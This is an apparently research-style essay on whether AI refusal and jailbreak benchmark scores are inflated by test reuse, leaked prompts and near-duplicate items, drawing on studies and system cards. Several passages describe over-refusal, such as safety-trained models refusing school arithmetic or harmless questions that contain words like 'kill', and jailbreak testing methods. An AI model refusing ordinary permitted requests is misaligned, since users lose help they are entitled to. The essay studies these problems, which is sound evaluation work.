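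Similarity between models also limits only the gains a developer can get by trying many variants and keeping one that scored well by luck. Suppose a developer instead reads the three prompts out of 100 that a model failed and adds training examples to fix them. The new model agrees with its predecessor on the other 97 prompts and improves on all three, but the similarity between the models is no reason to expect those gains to carry over to new prompts.

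### How much a score gives away

The random-sheet recipe works because scores leak the answer key, and they leak it fastest when each question has only two possible answers. Changing one answer on a yes/no test moves the score up or down, which shows the correct answer, so about 100 submissions expose the whole key to a 100-question test. With a thousand possible answers per question, a wrong guess rules out only one of them.

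*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves this intuition formally. After k submissions to a test of n items with m possible answers each, the worst-case inflation is about √(k/(nm)), up to logarithmic factors and as long as k is not too large. Reaching a given level of inflation therefore takes at least about m times as many submissions as the formula for a yes/no test would suggest. A follow-up, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), settled how the possible overfitting depends on the numbers of answers, submissions and items.

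Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet deliberately. They started from a model with 75.1% accuracy and used 5,200 submissions in each version of the attack:

- Using the model's own probabilities for each image as a starting point gained 0.42 points.
- Concentrating on the 10,000 images about which the model was least confident gained 1.44 points.
- Choosing only between the model's two favourite answers for each of those images gained 3.0 points.

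The gain was largest in the last version, which cut the possible answers for each test item from a thousand to two. Even so, 3 points is a small gain for a determined attack, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would carry one out by accident.

The theorem is a misleading guide to public refusal tests, even though they usually have two outcomes, which seems to put them in its most vulnerable category. It concerns an analyst who doesn't know the right answers and learns about them only through scores, whereas anyone who opens a public refusal suite knows them all. These tests therefore lack the protection that many classes gave ImageNet, but they don't need it, because it protected against answers leaking through scores.

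### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less information. When a submission beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best again, so contestants never see the small score changes they could overfit to.

The proof uses the same list of possible histories as before, but the list is much shorter. If the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 60%, at most eight more improvements can appear, however many models people submit. Because few histories are possible, the proof has to cover few models. With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error is on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which rises very slowly with the number of submissions. In a simulated attack, an ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly drifted away from the models' true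 performance, while the Ladder's stayed close to it. On submissions from a real Kaggle contest with little overfitting, the two leaderboards hardly differed.

Hardt and Recht think research culture works somewhat like the Ladder algorithm. Researchers publish a model only if it clearly improves on the best earlier one, so the community adapts to fewer scores than it produces. They regard this and model similarity as only part of the explanation.

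This explanation is weak for refusal tests. With 1,000 submissions, and ignoring constants, the Ladder's error bound is about 7 points for ImageNet but 29 for AdvBench. More importantly, a filter on publication doesn't restrict what a developer sees in private. A company that runs a public suite itself sees every score, including changes of a single prompt, and which prompts its model failed. Near saturation, the filter stops working altogether. If the best published refusal rate is 98%, no later model can beat it by 3 points, but a developer can still work on the remaining failures.

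Publication also selects for defences that lower attack success on the usual prompts and for jailbreaks that raise it. The selection of jailbreaks can make models appear *less* safe on those prompts than they would be against the same jailbreaks on new prompts.

### When every right answer is a refusal

A program that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" will score 100% on a suite of harmful requests, whereas giving every ImageNet image the same label scores 0.1%.

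The program would also score 100% on a fresh replication, so its adaptivity gap is zero and it hasn't overfitted. To a lesser extent, the same is true of a model whose developer reacts to a low refusal rate by making it more cautious about everything, because its score rises on old and new prompts alike. Blanket caution has drawbacks that the adaptivity gap doesn't measure, but it may well be the easiest way to raise a refusal rate. This is a reason to expect less adaptive overfitting in refusal suites than their small size would suggest.

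*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives a real example that comes close to the refuse-everything program. A version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been deliberately removed was trained to refuse again on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests were either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 prompts made by removing the harm from the harmful requests.

| Llama 3 version | Attack success, JailbreakBench (%) | Attack success, SORRY-Bench (%) | Refused maths problems, GSM8K (%) | Refused general questions, Koala (%) |
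|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 80 | 85.7 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Trained with general instructions | 0 | 1.4 | 95.8 | 57.2 |
| Trained with prompts derived from harmful ones | 3 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 21.1 |

Of the three models, the one that refuses to do school arithmetic has the lowest attack success rate. A developer who chose the version with the best score on these harmful suites would pick it, and its score would probably hold up on new harmful prompts. A replication that contained only harmful requests would not detect that the model also refuses harmless ones.

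A model has overfitted to a refusal suite only if it refuses because of features that the suite's prompts have and other harmful requests lack. If those features are specific to the particular prompts, such as a surplus of requests about locks, the model's score will drop on a fresh replication. But the new prompts will share any features that come from the recipe for writing them, such as a blunt one-sentence style, and the score will hold. Only prompts written differently would then lower it, and that drop would count as distribution shift. A faithful replication could therefore show almost no drop even if years of tuning had fitted models closely to the suite's style.

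### What harmless prompts change

Including harmless prompts in a refusal test lowers the score of a model that refuses everything. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest to test refusal and reports that it has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A model that refuses everything would handle 44% of these correctly, and one that answers everything would handle 56%. To do better than that, a model has to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, which makes the test more like image recognition.

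A combined percentage still depends on an arbitrary mixture of safe and unsafe prompts. XSTest has more safe prompts than unsafe ones, so a model that answers everything scores higher than one that refuses everything. If the numbers were swapped, the ranking would reverse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports XSTest refusal rates separately for safe and unsafe prompts. It also assesses separately whether a reply is harmful, since a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing dangerous.

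Models that score the same on harmful prompts can differ greatly on harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests. The first learned to give a stock refusal and then explain the danger, and the second learned to give only the explanation. Both then complied with 2% of AdvBench requests. On XSTest's safe prompts, the first complied with 39%, refusing for example to explain how to blow up a balloon, and the second complied with 71%.

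Adding harmless prompts also gives developers something new to overfit. The model should now answer some prompts and refuse others, but developers can still easily tell which are which, since a question about blowing up balloons is obviously harmless. A developer could train a model to recognise trick questions that pair an alarming verb with an innocent object. The model's over-refusal rate on the suite would fall, but it might still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses that contains no such trick. Because this shortcut requires the model to comply with one style of prompt and refuse another, a replication with fresh prompts of both kinds is more likely to catch it than one with harmful prompts alone.

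### A trait that developers can train directly

Raising accuracy on ImageNet generally took better models, and better models also do well on new photographs. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment shows how much the damage from reuse depends on the kind of tuning. As a check, they trained their classifiers directly on the test items, and every design scored between 98.9% and 100%, so the classifiers were capable of overfitting. Adjusting a few settings such as the learning rate didn't make them overfit, because each setting affects the whole model at once and can't target individual items.

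Safety training can target individual kinds of prompt, and it needs few examples. Kim and Kim used 256 safety examples, alongside 1,024 general instructions, to get base models (which have had no training as assistants) down to the 2% compliance on AdvBench. The models probably didn't have to learn what harm is. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied three code-writing models that had lost most of their refusals through training on harmful examples. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests, with a score above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Safety training can therefore change whether a model refuses harmful requests without much change in its ability to recognise them. The experiment fitted a new classifier to each model, so it doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived.

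If a model already recognises harm, a few hundred training examples might be enough to teach it to refuse whenever it recognises harm, but they might equally teach it to refuse in response to the wording of those examples. Recent experiments show signs of both.

Kim and Kim's Llama model trained on the stock refusals complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, but 25% in HarmBench and 27% in SORRY-Bench, two broader suites. A Mistral model with the same training complied with 1%, 21% and 20%. Training on a few hundred examples can therefore produce a nearly perfect AdvBench score while the model still complies with a fifth or more of the requests in other suites. This isn't adaptive overfitting, since the training examples came from a different dataset and the broader suites contain harder or more elaborately worded requests.

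A second experiment by Kim and Kim looked at individual words. They took the training set with explanations alone and added the stock refusal only to answers whose request contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They repeated this for five words and then tried each model on harmless questions containing them. Compliance fell for the chosen word every time:

- from 80% to 70% for "drug"
- from 82% to 76% for "kill"
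- from 60% to 36% for "money"
- from 64% to 52% for "steal"
- from 88% to 72% for "shoot"

Each word had 50 questions, so the drop for "kill" is only three questions. Compliance on "money" questions fell to 42% even when a different word was chosen. The overall pattern still suggests that a few dozen examples can tie refusal to a word.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* measured how far refusal extends beyond the training prompts. It took harmful training requests, such as one about breaking into a filing cabinet, and removed the harm while keeping the rest of the wording. The Llama 3 model refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests before refusal training and 71% afterwards, even though harmless examples had most of the weight in training. The rate fell to 45% when the wording was furthest from the original. The model had learned to refuse partly in response to harmless phrasing, and it refused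 less often as that phrasing changed. The test used only harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether refusal of harmful requests weakens in the same way.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggests broader generalisation. During the early and middle phases of safety training, the probability of refusing even normal prompts rose to about 10%. Refusal spread well beyond the training examples, to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

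The usual remedy for unequal preparation wouldn't work for refusal, because refusal is so easy to train. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that model rankings have held up across tests much better than scores have, but that language models disrupt this pattern because some have been trained more for a given test than others. It recommends training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with mathematics and knowledge tests. With refusal, a few hundred examples in the style of AdvBench would bring nearly every model close to a perfect score. The comparison would then measure the effect of those examples rather than how readily each model refused when it was released.

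## Which safety benchmarks have been exposed, and how?

Anyone can download the AdvBench prompts, so examples in that style are easy to find. The same is true of the other long-used suites in the table below, whose items are all public.

Developers still report results on some of these suites. In June 2026, Anthropic gave BBQ, a test of social bias, its own section in a system card (the safety report published with a model). *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a model for cybersecurity work, reports a HarmBench pass rate of 93% with safety instructions in the prompt and 98.25% with a guard model added. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes XSTest and BBQ, and the institute's earlier *Tulu 3* (2024) includes TruthfulQA.

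OpenAI's recent jailbreak tests use its own prompts. In 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* listed a StrongREJECT score of 0.97 for o3. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described its StrongREJECT test as inserting a known jailbreak into one of its own refusal prompts, so a score on that test doesn't measure refusal of StrongREJECT's published requests. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only in-house prompts. Attacker models wrote its fixed set of prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower on it than Astra. Half of that set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

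| Suite | Year | Items | What it measures | Example of recent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Refusal of blunt harmful requests | Research papers, 2026 |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | Refusal of harmful requests under attack | Cybersecurity model, January 2026 |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | Resistance to jailbreaks | Research papers, 2026 |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | Whether a jailbroken reply gives real help with harm | OpenAI, 2025 |
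| XSTest | 2023 | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | Over-refusal | *Olmo 3*, December 2025 |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 (450 in the first version) | Refusal across 44 kinds of harm | Research papers, 2026 |
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | 817 | Whether models repeat common falsehoods | *Tulu 3*, 2024 |
| BBQ | 2022 | 58,492 | Social bias in answers to questions | Anthropic, June 2026 |

### Choosing between versions by score

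Few developers describe how they choose between versions of a model. *Tulu 3* does, as part of a full recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. The team guided its work by the unweighted average of twelve scores. One was TruthfulQA, and another was an average over six safety tests, including HarmBench.

The team revised its mix of training data over several rounds while tracking these scores. It also repeated one training stage, changing only the random seed, and kept the run with the highest average score. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model scored between 59.8 and 60.1. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

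This is selection on the test set, but it put little pressure on refusal because the safety average makes up only a twelfth of the total. In the smaller model, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5 over the later training stages while the overall average rose from 60.6 to 65.1, a trade-off that a team focused on its safety score would have been unlikely to accept.

Developers who work only on safety have more reason to tune against one suite, and HarmBench makes this easy because it includes attack tools, a public classifier for judging replies and a method of adversarial training. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it "especially valuable for iterative safety training". If developers use HarmBench this way and then report their score on it, they are reporting the same measure that guided the training.

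### Prompts copied into training data

The Tülu 3 team also checked public training sets for copies of its test items. It counted an item as overlapping when more than half of the item's tokens (words or pieces of words) were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example.

Others have run similar checks on their own data. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) used 16 public benchmarks to train the model Qwen 3.5 27B to refuse supportively, for example by suggesting a helpline. They then found 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts in their training split. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports an audit of a safety training corpus against three refusal tests, one drawn from the dataset BeaverTails.

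| Training data | Test | Share of test items found in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (chat logs) | HarmBench | 9.4% | *Tulu 3* |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (chat logs) | TruthfulQA | 9.2% | *Tulu 3* |
| ShareGPT (chats that users posted online) | TruthfulQA | 19.1% | *Tulu 3* |
| WildJailbreak (safety examples) | HarmBench | 6.3% | *Tulu 3* |
| PSYCHOSAFE training split | SORRY-Bench | 8.4% | Barmina and colleagues |
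| Safety corpus | AdvBench | 0.4% | *Similar Models Learn Differently* |
| Safety corpus | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 1.5% | *Similar Models Learn Differently* |
| Safety corpus | BeaverTails | 19.6% | *Similar Models Learn Differently* |

The matching rules differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The Tülu 3 team left out the two sets of chat logs and removed the matching examples from WildJailbreak. Barmina and colleagues dropped the 37 prompts from the test. Anyone who trained on the original datasets without removing the overlap would have trained on test items.

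Overlap of this size can't directly inflate a score by much. The original Qwen model complied with 17.1% of the 403 SORRY-Bench prompts that had not leaked. If it had also memorised a refusal for each of the 37 leaked prompts, its compliance rate over all 440 would have been 15.7%, which is 1.4 points lower.

Overlap checks can also miss a great deal because their results can depend heavily on wording. *HARC* (2026), a paper on refusal training, reports no exact copies of its attack prompts in the training data, though one training set covered the same topics. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a guard model, found that 27.1% of a Russian test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) overlapped with the training data, compared with 0.07% of an English test translated from the same original items.

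To check the training data of its Nemotron 3.5 models for benchmark material, Nvidia had a language model examine likely matches and separate copies, paraphrases and leaked answers from harmless overlap (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Nvidia removed 20,671 training samples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The check treats shared style as harmless, which is sensible for mathematics because knowing a problem's style doesn't solve it, but a model can learn to refuse requests because of their style.

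Barmina and colleagues' results may be an example. On the 403 SORRY-Bench prompts that had not leaked, training reduced the model's compliance from 17.1% to 0.0%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts also fell, from 59.0% to 17.0%. Barmina and colleagues attribute this to training on only five kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm, but that doesn't explain why the trained model complied with almost nothing in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds. SORRY-Bench and the training data both draw on public safety datasets, so the model may have learned to refuse requests written in their style. The two tests also used different graders, which could account for some of the contrast.

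### New suites built from old ones

AdvBench and HarmBench also supplied material for later suites. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench among their derivatives. By its count, more than 5,700 papers cite these five suites and a sixth, SG-Bench. Not every citing paper will have run the tests, but the figure gives an idea of how many researchers know the prompts. *Olmo 3* used another test that draws on HarmBench, Do-Anything-Now, which puts adapted HarmBench requests into well-known jailbreak templates.

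Good scores on several of these suites are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Tuning a model against AdvBench also partly prepares it for suites derived from AdvBench, even if its developers never used them. Researchers who want a fresh replication can't start from the old prompts, because a model that has learned to refuse particular AdvBench requests may well recognise reworded versions. The new score would then include the same inflation the replication was meant to detect.

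### Prompts in providers' logs

Researchers who test a closed model have to send their prompts to the company that runs it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) warns that the company may then train on those prompts, so running a test can leak it. Researchers often send the prompts without the correct answers, but the paper cites evidence that training on text from the same domain helps a model even without answers. The missing answers hardly matter for harmful requests, since the correct answer is always a refusal.

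OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists user-provided information among the sources of training data, but this doesn't show that any safety test was included. The best public evidence that test prompts end up in logs comes from chat datasets that others have released. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations collected by the group that started Chatbot Arena. The Tülu 3 team found matches in it for 75% of the items in JailbreakTrigger, another jailbreak test, and 90% of those in Do-Anything-Now.

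These high figures may show only that jailbreak templates were in circulation. Templates are often much longer than the requests inside them, so a template alone can produce a match on more than half of the tokens. Test authors also collect templates from the internet, so some prompts may have been in the chats before they were in the test. HarmBench's 9.4% is probably a better guide to how many of the requests themselves people had typed in.

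Logging can also expose hidden tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with private items, declined to run its verified evaluation on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required data retention, and the foundation would not let its private items be retained. Safety prompts are also easier for a provider to notice than reasoning puzzles. MLCommons, an industry body that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, notes that sending thousands of harmful prompts through ordinary access would trigger a provider's abuse detection, so it makes agreements with providers before testing.

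### Repeated requests and alarming words

Exposure matters more when a suite's prompts are similar, because a fix for one will often work for others. Golchin and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, measured how similar the prompts are within AdvBench and within HarmBench. They compared every pair of prompts in a suite and counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a given threshold. For comparison, they used samples of the same size from GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

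Only about 11% of AdvBench's items are unique at a similarity threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% in the matched mathematics sample. More than 45% of AdvBench's items have a near-copy even at 0.95, and more than 11% do at 0.99. HarmBench also consists of harmful requests, yet about 84% of its items are unique at 0.85, so most of AdvBench's repetition can't be explained by short requests about crime being more alike than word problems.

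Near-copies shrink the effective sample, the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise score. If n prompts fall into groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two prompts from the same group, then

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that AdvBench's 520 requests formed 104 groups of five. If a model always responded the same way to all five requests in a group, ρ would be 1 and the suite would be as informative as 104 independent prompts. If ρ were 0.5, it would be as informative as 173. For a model with a true refusal rate of 95%, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points when ρ is 1, 1.7 when ρ is 0.5, and 1.0 if all 520 prompts were independent.

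Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication makes models look safer than they are. Repetition alone makes a score noisier, but it raises the score only if models refuse the repeated requests more readily than the rest. Repetition also increases how much a developer can gain from tuning. In the illustration, a developer who corrects one type of failure can gain five items, or about one percentage point, even if the model improves only on that group of repeated requests.

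Duplicates would also undermine the cleanest check for adaptive overfitting, a random split into public and hidden halves. If an AdvBench request has four near-copies, there is a 94% chance that at least one lands in the other half. Developers who tuned on the public half would in effect be tuning on much of the hidden half too, so scores on the two halves could agree despite heavy overfitting. To avoid this, the split has to keep each group of near-copies in the same half.

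Golchin and Wetter also looked at the most frequent words and phrases in the two suites combined. Many are openly incriminating, such as "without getting caught", "steal confidential information" and "commit identity theft". They argue that real attackers seldom write like this, and that the phrases seem designed to trigger a model's safeguards. Their word clouds show which phrases are common but not what share of prompts contain one. If the share is large, a developer could learn from a few minutes of reading which phrases a model needs to refuse.

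### Scoring the precautions

Benchmark creators can make overfitting harder, for instance by hiding items or limiting how often developers may run the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 26 benchmarks on such precautions with a method called BenchRisk. The paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it and 196 possible remedies. One of the five BenchRisk scores, longevity, covers the failures that make a benchmark less reliable over time.

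McGregor and colleagues give each failure a starting likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, which they set by judgement. Each remedy that a benchmark's creators have adopted cuts the likelihood, the severity or both by a fixed fraction. The benchmark earns points equal to the drop in the product of likelihood and severity. They add up the points for all longevity failures and rescale the total so that 0 means no risk removed and 100 means all known risk removed.

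One of these failures is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which makes adaptive overfitting possible. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark scores the difference, 0.56 points.

The median longevity score is 5.5 out of 100, which MLCommons reports as 5. Only two of the eight suites in the table above, TruthfulQA and BBQ, are among the 26, and both score 0. AILuminate, whose prompts are private, has the highest score, 75. Some of BenchRisk's authors also worked on AILuminate, although MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, and many of the listed failures came up during AILuminate's development. The scoring is also partly subjective. When five of the authors separately judged which remedies BBQ had adopted, their agreement was moderate (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is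 perfect).

A benchmark with a low longevity score had little protection against overfitting, but that doesn't mean overfitting happened. GSM8K scores 5, yet the strongest models of mid-2024 did about as well on its replication as on the original. A high score doesn't rule out overfitting either. The private version of ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test, has the second-highest longevity score, 52, but its creators suspect that about 10,000 evaluations over four years have led to overfitting.

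## Do refusal and jailbreak scores fall on freshly written prompts?

Refusal scores often fall on newly written prompts, but their writers usually intend them to be harder. Even the studies closest to a replication did not keep an old suite's recipe and grader while changing only the prompts. They can still narrow down how much of a drop adaptive overfitting might explain.

### Harder sets from OpenAI and Anthropic

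OpenAI and Anthropic test new models on their own refusal prompts, where the models have little room left to improve. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 replied harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached 99.64% on an updated set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the company's standard set "relatively saturated" and said OpenAI would soon stop publishing it.

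OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote harder sets and, for a while, reported scores on both the old and new sets. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a safe reply. OpenAI's scores come from its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and Anthropic's come from its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's harder set is only in English, so the table uses only the English scores from its older set.

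| Model | Older set (%) | Harder set (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 83 | −15 |
| o1 | 99 | 92 | −7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 99 | 85 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11 | 99.18 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48 | 99.28 | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60 | 98.40 | −0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00 | 98.62 | −0.38 |

OpenAI described its harder set as "more difficult" and said it had created the set to measure further progress, so its models should score lower there even if nobody had tuned them to the old one. The same increase in difficulty could explain all three models' drops, even though the drops look uneven. A score rounded to 99% could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, and within that rounding a single shift in difficulty on the probit scale fits all three models. Tuning to the old set may also have contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from three models whose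 old scores differ by one point.

OpenAI's next replacement, the Production Benchmarks, consists of long conversations modelled on real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company built them around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. A model will score low on a test made from its own failures, whether or not it had overfitted to the old test.

Anthropic's comparison is much closer to a replication. The older set contains 6,000 handwritten prompts, both harmful and harmless. For the harder set, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all, then rewrote them in various styles and made the harmful requests less explicit. The company also says it uses the older evaluations to find and fix regressions during training, which is the kind of repeated use that can cause adaptive overfitting. If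 the models' near-perfect scores had depended on the handwritten prompts, the scores should have dropped noticeably on the 70,000 new harmful ones, but the largest drop was 0.38 points.

That is good evidence against a large adaptivity gap in how these models refuse single harmful requests. It would be stronger if Anthropic had also tested other companies' models to help show how hard the new prompts are. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the "harder" set, so the new prompts may be easier in some respects, which could hide an adaptivity gap. Anthropic may also have trained its models on generated prompts of a similar style. When scores are near 100%, a small drop can also mean a large relative increase in failures. Haiku 4.5 failed on 1.00% of the old requests and 1.38% of the new ones, an increase of more than a third.

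The choice of topics can matter more than whether the prompts are new. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 97.84% on a revised standard set and 99.14% on the harder set. The revision added a category on illegal and controlled substances, where the model failed more than a quarter of the time. That category accounts for almost all of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which scored 99.27% on the revised set.

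### Generated prompts against old public tests

Outside the companies, the largest comparison of old and new prompts comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, scored 24 models on newly generated prompts and compared the results with the models' scores on a leaderboard of older public tests. They built the refusal part in four steps:

1. A language model wrote harmful requests based on a public database of AI incidents and on existing test prompts, and varied the wording of many of them.
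2. Three small models answered the requests. Their results steered the writing towards requests that some models refuse and others fulfil.
3. A larger panel of open models answered all 4,656 candidates. An algorithm then chose 1,768 of them for difficulty, disagreement among the models, variety, and distance from the old tests. Disagreement had the most weight.
4. The models under study, none of which had helped choose the prompts, answered the final set, and a guard model graded the replies.

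Deniz and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Old test | What it scores | τ with the new refusal set |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | Refusal | 0.658 |
| WildGuard | Refusal | 0.636 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Refusal | 0.540 |
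| Simple Safety | Refusal | 0.448 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Refusal | 0.398 |
| LlamaGuard-2 | Refusal | 0.366 |
| LlamaGuard-1 | Refusal | 0.185 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harmful language in replies | −0.164 |
| Perspective API | Harmful language in replies | −0.233 |
| Average of the seven refusal tests | Refusal | 0.670 |
| Average of all nine | Mixed | −0.016 |

The leaderboard's overall safety score mixes refusal with a different trait, so the last row alone is not evidence that old safety scores are unrelated to behaviour on new prompts. The two moderation tests rate the language of a model's replies, and models that refuse often can score badly on them. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, handled 98% to 99% of the new harmful requests safely but scored only about 42% on OpenAI Moderation. Without those two tests, the old and new scores rank about 84% of model pairs in the same order.

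The correlation of 0.670 is still well below what we would expect if the prompt sets differed only by chance. Deniz and colleagues ran their entire generation process three times, and the resulting sets ranked the models almost identically, with an average τ of about 0.93. Two new sets therefore rank about 3% of model pairs in opposite order, compared with about 16% for the old refusal tests and the new set. Tuning to the old tests could explain some of this difference, as could the different topics, styles and graders.

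The scores are harder to interpret than the rankings. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% on the old leaderboard to 51.7% on the new prompts, and GPT-4o fell from 97.3% to 68.0%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3% on both, and Qwen 3.5 27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. The old figures include the moderation tests, so comparing them with the new ones does not isolate a change in refusal. The algorithm also favored prompts on which a panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models disagreed or failed, which may have disadvantaged closely related models such as Llama 3.3. Replacing the three small models in step 2 with stronger ones hardly changed the final ranking (τ = 0.928), but that check did not change the panel in step 3.

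The choice of grader matters even more. Across 20 models, the main grader rated an average of 75.1% of replies safe, while LlamaGuard 4 rated 96.0% of the same replies safe. Changing the grader alone moves the average by 21 points. The paper also reports inconsistent results from the main grader, with GPT-4o at 68.0% in one table and 42.0% in another. Drops measured this way cannot give a reliable estimate of an adaptivity gap.

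### What matching rankings rule out

Agreement was similar for over-refusal in the same study. Old and new sets of harmless prompts ranked 82.1% of model pairs in the same order, and models moved by 2.65 places on average. A comparison with HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, covers only ten models but includes HarmBench, one of the long-used public suites. HarmBench and the new refusal set ranked roughly 37 of 45 model pairs in the same order (τ = 0.644).

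Agreement at this level rules out one form of overfitting, in which some developers tuned hard to the old tests, others ignored them, and that difference explains most of the variation in scores. In that case, the tuned models would have fallen behind on new prompts, and many more pairs of models would have switched order.

Heavy overfitting can still leave a ranking unchanged. In the earlier invented example of four models, the most tuned one lost 20 points on the new test, but the order stayed the same, so τ would be exactly 1. Rankings also wouldn't reveal overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

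Old and new tests are also more likely to rank models in the same order when the models differ widely in general caution. On the new refusal set, the share of safe replies ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%, and almost any set of harmful requests would rank models that far apart in the same order. Modest overfitting could show up in the order of models with similar scores, but those models are also the most likely to switch places by chance. Even a difference in rankings would not prove overfitting, because the old and new tests may cover different harms.

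For over-refusal, Deniz and colleagues list old and new scores for every model, which allows a comparison of the scores' size as well as their order. None of the 24 models complied with a smaller share of the new harmless prompts than of the old ones. A straight line fitted to the scores has a slope of about 1.0, so each extra point on the old tests corresponds to about one extra point on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should have pushed the slope below 1, and so should the 100% ceiling, since several models complied with more than 99% of the new prompts. The new prompts were evidently easier, so the old scores could still be inflated by a similar amount for all the models, but there is no sign that gains on the old tests failed to carry over to the new ones.

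### XSTest and newer tests of over-refusal

That reassuring slope is for an average of four old tests, and XSTest, the oldest well-known one, differs from the other three. A model's rank on XSTest barely predicts its rank on the new over-refusal set, with a correlation of τ = −0.163, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. OR-Bench, a newer public set of harmless prompts that look risky, correlates with the new set at τ = 0.596.

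Heavy tuning to XSTest might produce this, but so would saturation. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so if most models refuse just a handful, chance differences on a few prompts decide the ranking. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on the public XSTest and OR-Bench sets. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44% of harmless prompts on XSTest, or about one in 250, and 0.80% on OR-Bench. Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% and 11.12%. Both models refused more often on OR-Bench, and Qwen still refused less often than Llama, as would happen if OR-Bench's prompts were simply harder to recognise as harmless.

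OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between XSTest and the company's own standard set. GPT-4o answered 89% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 71% of those in OpenAI's set. The rates were 92% and 79% for o1, and 85% and 71% for GPT-4.5. Some of OpenAI's harmless prompts contain a dangerous question in full, such as a request to translate a sentence about building a bomb, while XSTest's mostly use an alarming word in an innocent sense. This difference may well account for the whole gap, and its effect can't be separated from that of tuning using these figures.

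The most striking result comes from Anthropic's harder set of harmless prompts, which adds elaborate justifications and academic framing. The table shows how often each model wrongly refused these prompts, again in English only.

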